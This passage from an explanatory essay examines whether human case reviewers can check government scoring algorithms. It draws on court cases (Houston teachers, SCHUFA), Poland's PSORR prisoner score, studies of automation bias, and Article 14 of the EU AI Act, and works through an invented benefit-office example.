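A year later, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas was less willing to accept a secret score. The software company SAS rated teachers by their pupils' test results, and the district used the ratings to end contracts. SAS kept its code secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could verify the ratings. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but allowed them to go to trial on the claim that they had no fair way to contest a mistake. The district settled later that year and agreed not to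 dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence, while a low rating could by itself put a teacher's job at risk. The Houston judge also answered the trade-secret argument by saying that SAS could keep its secrets and the district could stop relying on them for dismissals. An agency can make disclosure to supervisors and courts a condition of the contract, and buy another product if the vendor refuses.

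### Poland's prisoner score

Poland now has a dispute much like Loomis's. Its prison service uses a system called PSORR to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and the result can influence decisions on temporary leave and early release. According to UA.News' *In Poland, refusal to disclose recidivism risk algorithm challenged*, which summarises Polish reports, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice minister in December 2025 for the source code, the factors, their weights and the expert opinions used to develop the system. The ministry refused, and the foundation complained to an administrative court.

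Fear that prisoners will game the score would be a weak reason to hide much of this information. A prisoner can't change his past convictions, and if he improves his score by finishing a training course or staying out of fights, the prison benefits. Gaming is an even weaker reason to withhold the expert opinions, because they should show whether there is evidence for the criteria.

Tomasz Guminiak, a judge in Opole, says that the report does not bind the court and that judges should treat it critically. He has seen cases in which PSORR gave a negative forecast and the prison director gave a positive opinion. But without knowing the factors and weights, a judge can't tell whether the forecast reflects something the director missed or a fact that should not matter. The scale runs from 20% to 100%, so even the least dangerous prisoner appears to have a one-in-five risk of reoffending. The ministry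 could explain this without disclosing any code.

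## Can officials who review each flagged case take the place of supervision?

Polish judges are free to disagree with a prisoner's score. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and France's CNAF have defended their own systems on similar grounds, arguing that the program only selects cases and a person decides them. This argument is serious because a case reviewer can do things a points table can't, such as phone a claimant, read a tenancy agreement or find out that a deposit was meant for a funeral. If she does her job well, she closes the wrongly flagged case and the claimant keeps her money.

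The judges in The Hague found the human review of SyRI's flags insufficient. A reviewer can correct an error she can see in a case file, but many faults in a scoring system never appear in any single file.

### What a reviewer sees from her desk

A reviewer who opens Anna's file can discover that the lodger has moved out. The reviewer will also clear Ben and Carla, but their data are accurate, so there is nothing to correct in their files. The doubtful criterion behind Ben's flag and the lowered cut-off behind Carla's will keep producing flags.

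| Fault | Can a reviewer find it in a flagged file? |
|---|---|
| Outdated address | Yes, if she checks it |
| Criterion that predicts nothing for seasonal workers | No, each case looks like an isolated wrong flag |
| Cut-off lowered without approval | No |
| More wrong flags in one group | No, this requires the number of honest people in each group |
| Overpayments that the system misses | No, nobody opens those files |

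Suppose eight reviewers share the benefit office's 1,000 flagged claims equally and make no mistakes. Each reviews 75 claims from group A and 50 from group B, and clears 55 people in group A and 45 in group B. Together they clear all 800 wrongly flagged claimants, who make up 440 of the 7,600 honest people in group A and 360 of the 1,900 in group B. Honest people in group B are therefore more than three times as likely to be flagged. None of the reviewers sees this, because each clears more people from group A and so it looks as if the system wrongly flags that group more often.

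A reviewer who kept a tally might get a hint, since she finds an overpayment in 20 of her 75 files from group A but only 5 of her 50 from group B. Even that hint would disappear if overpayments were twice as common in group B and the system had the same precision in both groups. Honest people in group B would still face double the risk of a wrong flag.

Real reviewers also make mistakes, and these can preserve the gap between the groups. If reviewers uphold 5% of the wrong flags in each group, they demand money from 22 honest people in group A and 18 in group B, which is 0.29% and 0.95% of the honest claimants in each group. The second rate is still more than three times the first, although the reviewers treated everyone alike. To close the gap, they would have to uphold wrong flags in group B less than a third as often as in group A, and they don't know that there is a gap.

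### Green's survey of 41 policies

Many rules rest on the assumption that a human check will protect people. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that staff have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Under those seven, reviewers are generally expected to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

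Green compared these expectations with research and concluded that people can't reliably meet any of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve each result without looking at it. Police in London believed facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people recommended for release based on their scores, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

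These examples illustrate two opposite problems that can both affect a human check. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when the advice is good.

Green also objects that human oversight makes weak systems look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

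Green's review is a strong warning, but it isn't a systematic count of studies, and some of its evidence applies only loosely to benefit checks. A benefit reviewer should have an easier job than a judge, because the reviewer can ask for payslips and find out whether someone was overpaid, while a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. But much of the research on automation bias comes from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where people could also have checked the facts and sometimes didn't.

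### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They trained models to predict who would do well. They then asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs drawn from this group, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

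About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

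Even this weak influence changed the results. Professionals without a model favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences still affected their choices whichever model they used.

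A reviewer would find it hard to notice the influence of biased scores on her own decisions. If they change five decisions in every 100, she may feel that she is judging independently, yet over 10,000 decisions they will have changed 500.

Choosing between strangers for a few euros is very different from reviewing a benefit claim. The participants also saw only the characteristics that the generic model used, so they had no other facts to correct it with. In later interviews with 13 of them, they said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the research, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

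### Child-protection staff who corrected the scores

Reviewers did much better in Allegheny County, where a technical fault created a test that would have been unethical to set up on purpose. After the county introduced its screening tool in 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so hotline staff sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores and compare them with staff decisions.

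Staff often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported their judgment, since the county accepted more than half of the investigated families in the first group for services, compared with 15% of those in the second.

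Staff were less successful with scores that were too high, the error that matters more to someone wrongly flagged. They were less likely to investigate a family with an inflated score only when that score was in the highest range. When the tool wrongly made investigation the default, staff investigated 57% of the referrals, compared with 66% of all referrals with that default. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, but staff review clearly did not remove most of the effect of a false alarm.

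De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did as well as they did because they had heard the calls, could look up the correct records in the county's data system, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits who have always worked with a score might therefore do worse. The staff compensated for many of the wrong scores, apparently without realising that the queries were broken.

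The strongest evidence that people and algorithms can work well together comes from a randomised trial in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for some reported families but not for others. The February 2026 version of *Better Together* reports that children in the first group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

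The teams didn't simply follow the scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores when they had the tool, though Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant.

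The trial shows that the score helped the social workers. It is less certain whether the social workers improved on the score, because the county could not let an algorithm decide alone and the researchers had to simulate the comparison. In the simulation, the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm by itself.

Findings on race in Allegheny also depend on what is being compared. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which staff overrode the tool's scores and so reduced the racial bias that would have resulted from using the scores alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change existing racial disparities. These findings can both be true because the first compares staff decisions with the algorithm's, while the second compares staff decisions before and after they got the tool.

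Unlike the professionals in the Commission's experiment, the child-protection staff had information that the model didn't have. A benefit reviewer who can ask for documents and has time to read them can also get such information, but one who sees only the score and the data behind it can't.

### Do explanations improve reviewers' judgment?

There is little experimental evidence that explaining a score makes reviewers better at judging it. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions more effectively. In some, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in one this happened even though the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. The fraud reviewers tested by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues likewise became more confident but not reliably more accurate.

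Both groups given a model in the Commission's experiment saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of explanations. But users of the generic model could see that it marked women down, and their choices still shifted against women.

These experiments did not test whether explanations help supervisors compare a system's criteria with the law. Reviewers may benefit from more practical explanations. If the screen shows that the register lists a second occupant and that the entry is 14 months old, the reviewer knows what to check. A chart that gives "shared address" a weight of 43% does not show her that the entry might be wrong.

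### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

How much officials rely on a score also matters in law. The GDPR generally prohibits basing decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender refused a woman credit, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general description but kept the weights secret. It argued that only its customers, such as the lender, made decisions.

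The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The EU judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

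A score that counts as an automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An authority therefore can't avoid these rules just by having an official sign the letter. But the court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much, and its ruling concerned a private agency that passed scores to other companies.

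In the invented benefit office, the answer can differ between steps. Reviewers reject 80% of the flags, so they don't draw strongly on the score when they decide whether to recover money. But the choice of whom to investigate depends entirely on the score. That choice falls under the ban only if an investigation affects people seriously enough, which is also in dispute in the French case against CNAF. The claimant's case would be much stronger if the office suspended payments as soon as a flag appeared.

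### What the AI Act asks of human oversight

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its results correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The public body that uses the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

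Supervision covers more than reviewing flagged cases. A benefit office would be wise to give part of the job to an employee who monitors monthly figures for the whole system. She could notice the gap between groups A and B, but she could not replace an outside supervisor because she would still work for the office.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people received training and explicit instructions to check the system. The Act also sets no minimum time for a review and does not require the office to test whether its reviewers catch errors. The full report on the Commission's experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), says that Article 14 still needs to be turned into practical measures.

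### When case review helps

Reviewers need enough time to look beyond the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. Suppose the benefit office has 2,000 hours a year for reviews. With 1,000 flags, each file gets two hours. If the office lowers the cut-off and flags 1,600 claims without hiring anyone, each file gets 75 minutes. The office should count this reduced review time as a disadvantage of a lower cut-off.

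Reviewers also need real authority to disagree. In Allegheny, staff need a supervisor's approval to override the default but not to follow it, so following the tool is easier. This rule may prevent careless overrides, but an office that uses it should also check a sample of cases where staff followed the score. Formal authority may not be enough if reviewers fear their managers will count every cleared claimant as a missed saving.

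The office should tell reviewers which facts led to a flag, where those facts came from and how old they are. It can show this after the reviewer has recorded a first impression of the case. Green describes asking people to think before they see an algorithm's advice as one of the more promising ways to improve decisions that people and algorithms make together. The office can hide the score, since a reviewer doesn't need it to check, for example, whether a claimant has a lodger.

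Records of individual overrides provide evidence about the system if someone outside the review team analyses them. That person should also check the overrides for bias, because professionals in the Commission's experiment sometimes rejected a model's advice to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving reviewers data about their own performance and biases, which would also address the participants' complaint that they lacked feedback.

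An office that relies on reviewers to catch a system's mistakes should test whether they do. It could mix 400 claims it has already verified as correct into the normal workload, with half marked as flagged. If reviewers wrongly found a problem in 12 of the 200 marked claims but only 4 of the 200 unmarked ones, the flag would probably be influencing them. Green would require agencies to present evidence that their human oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm.
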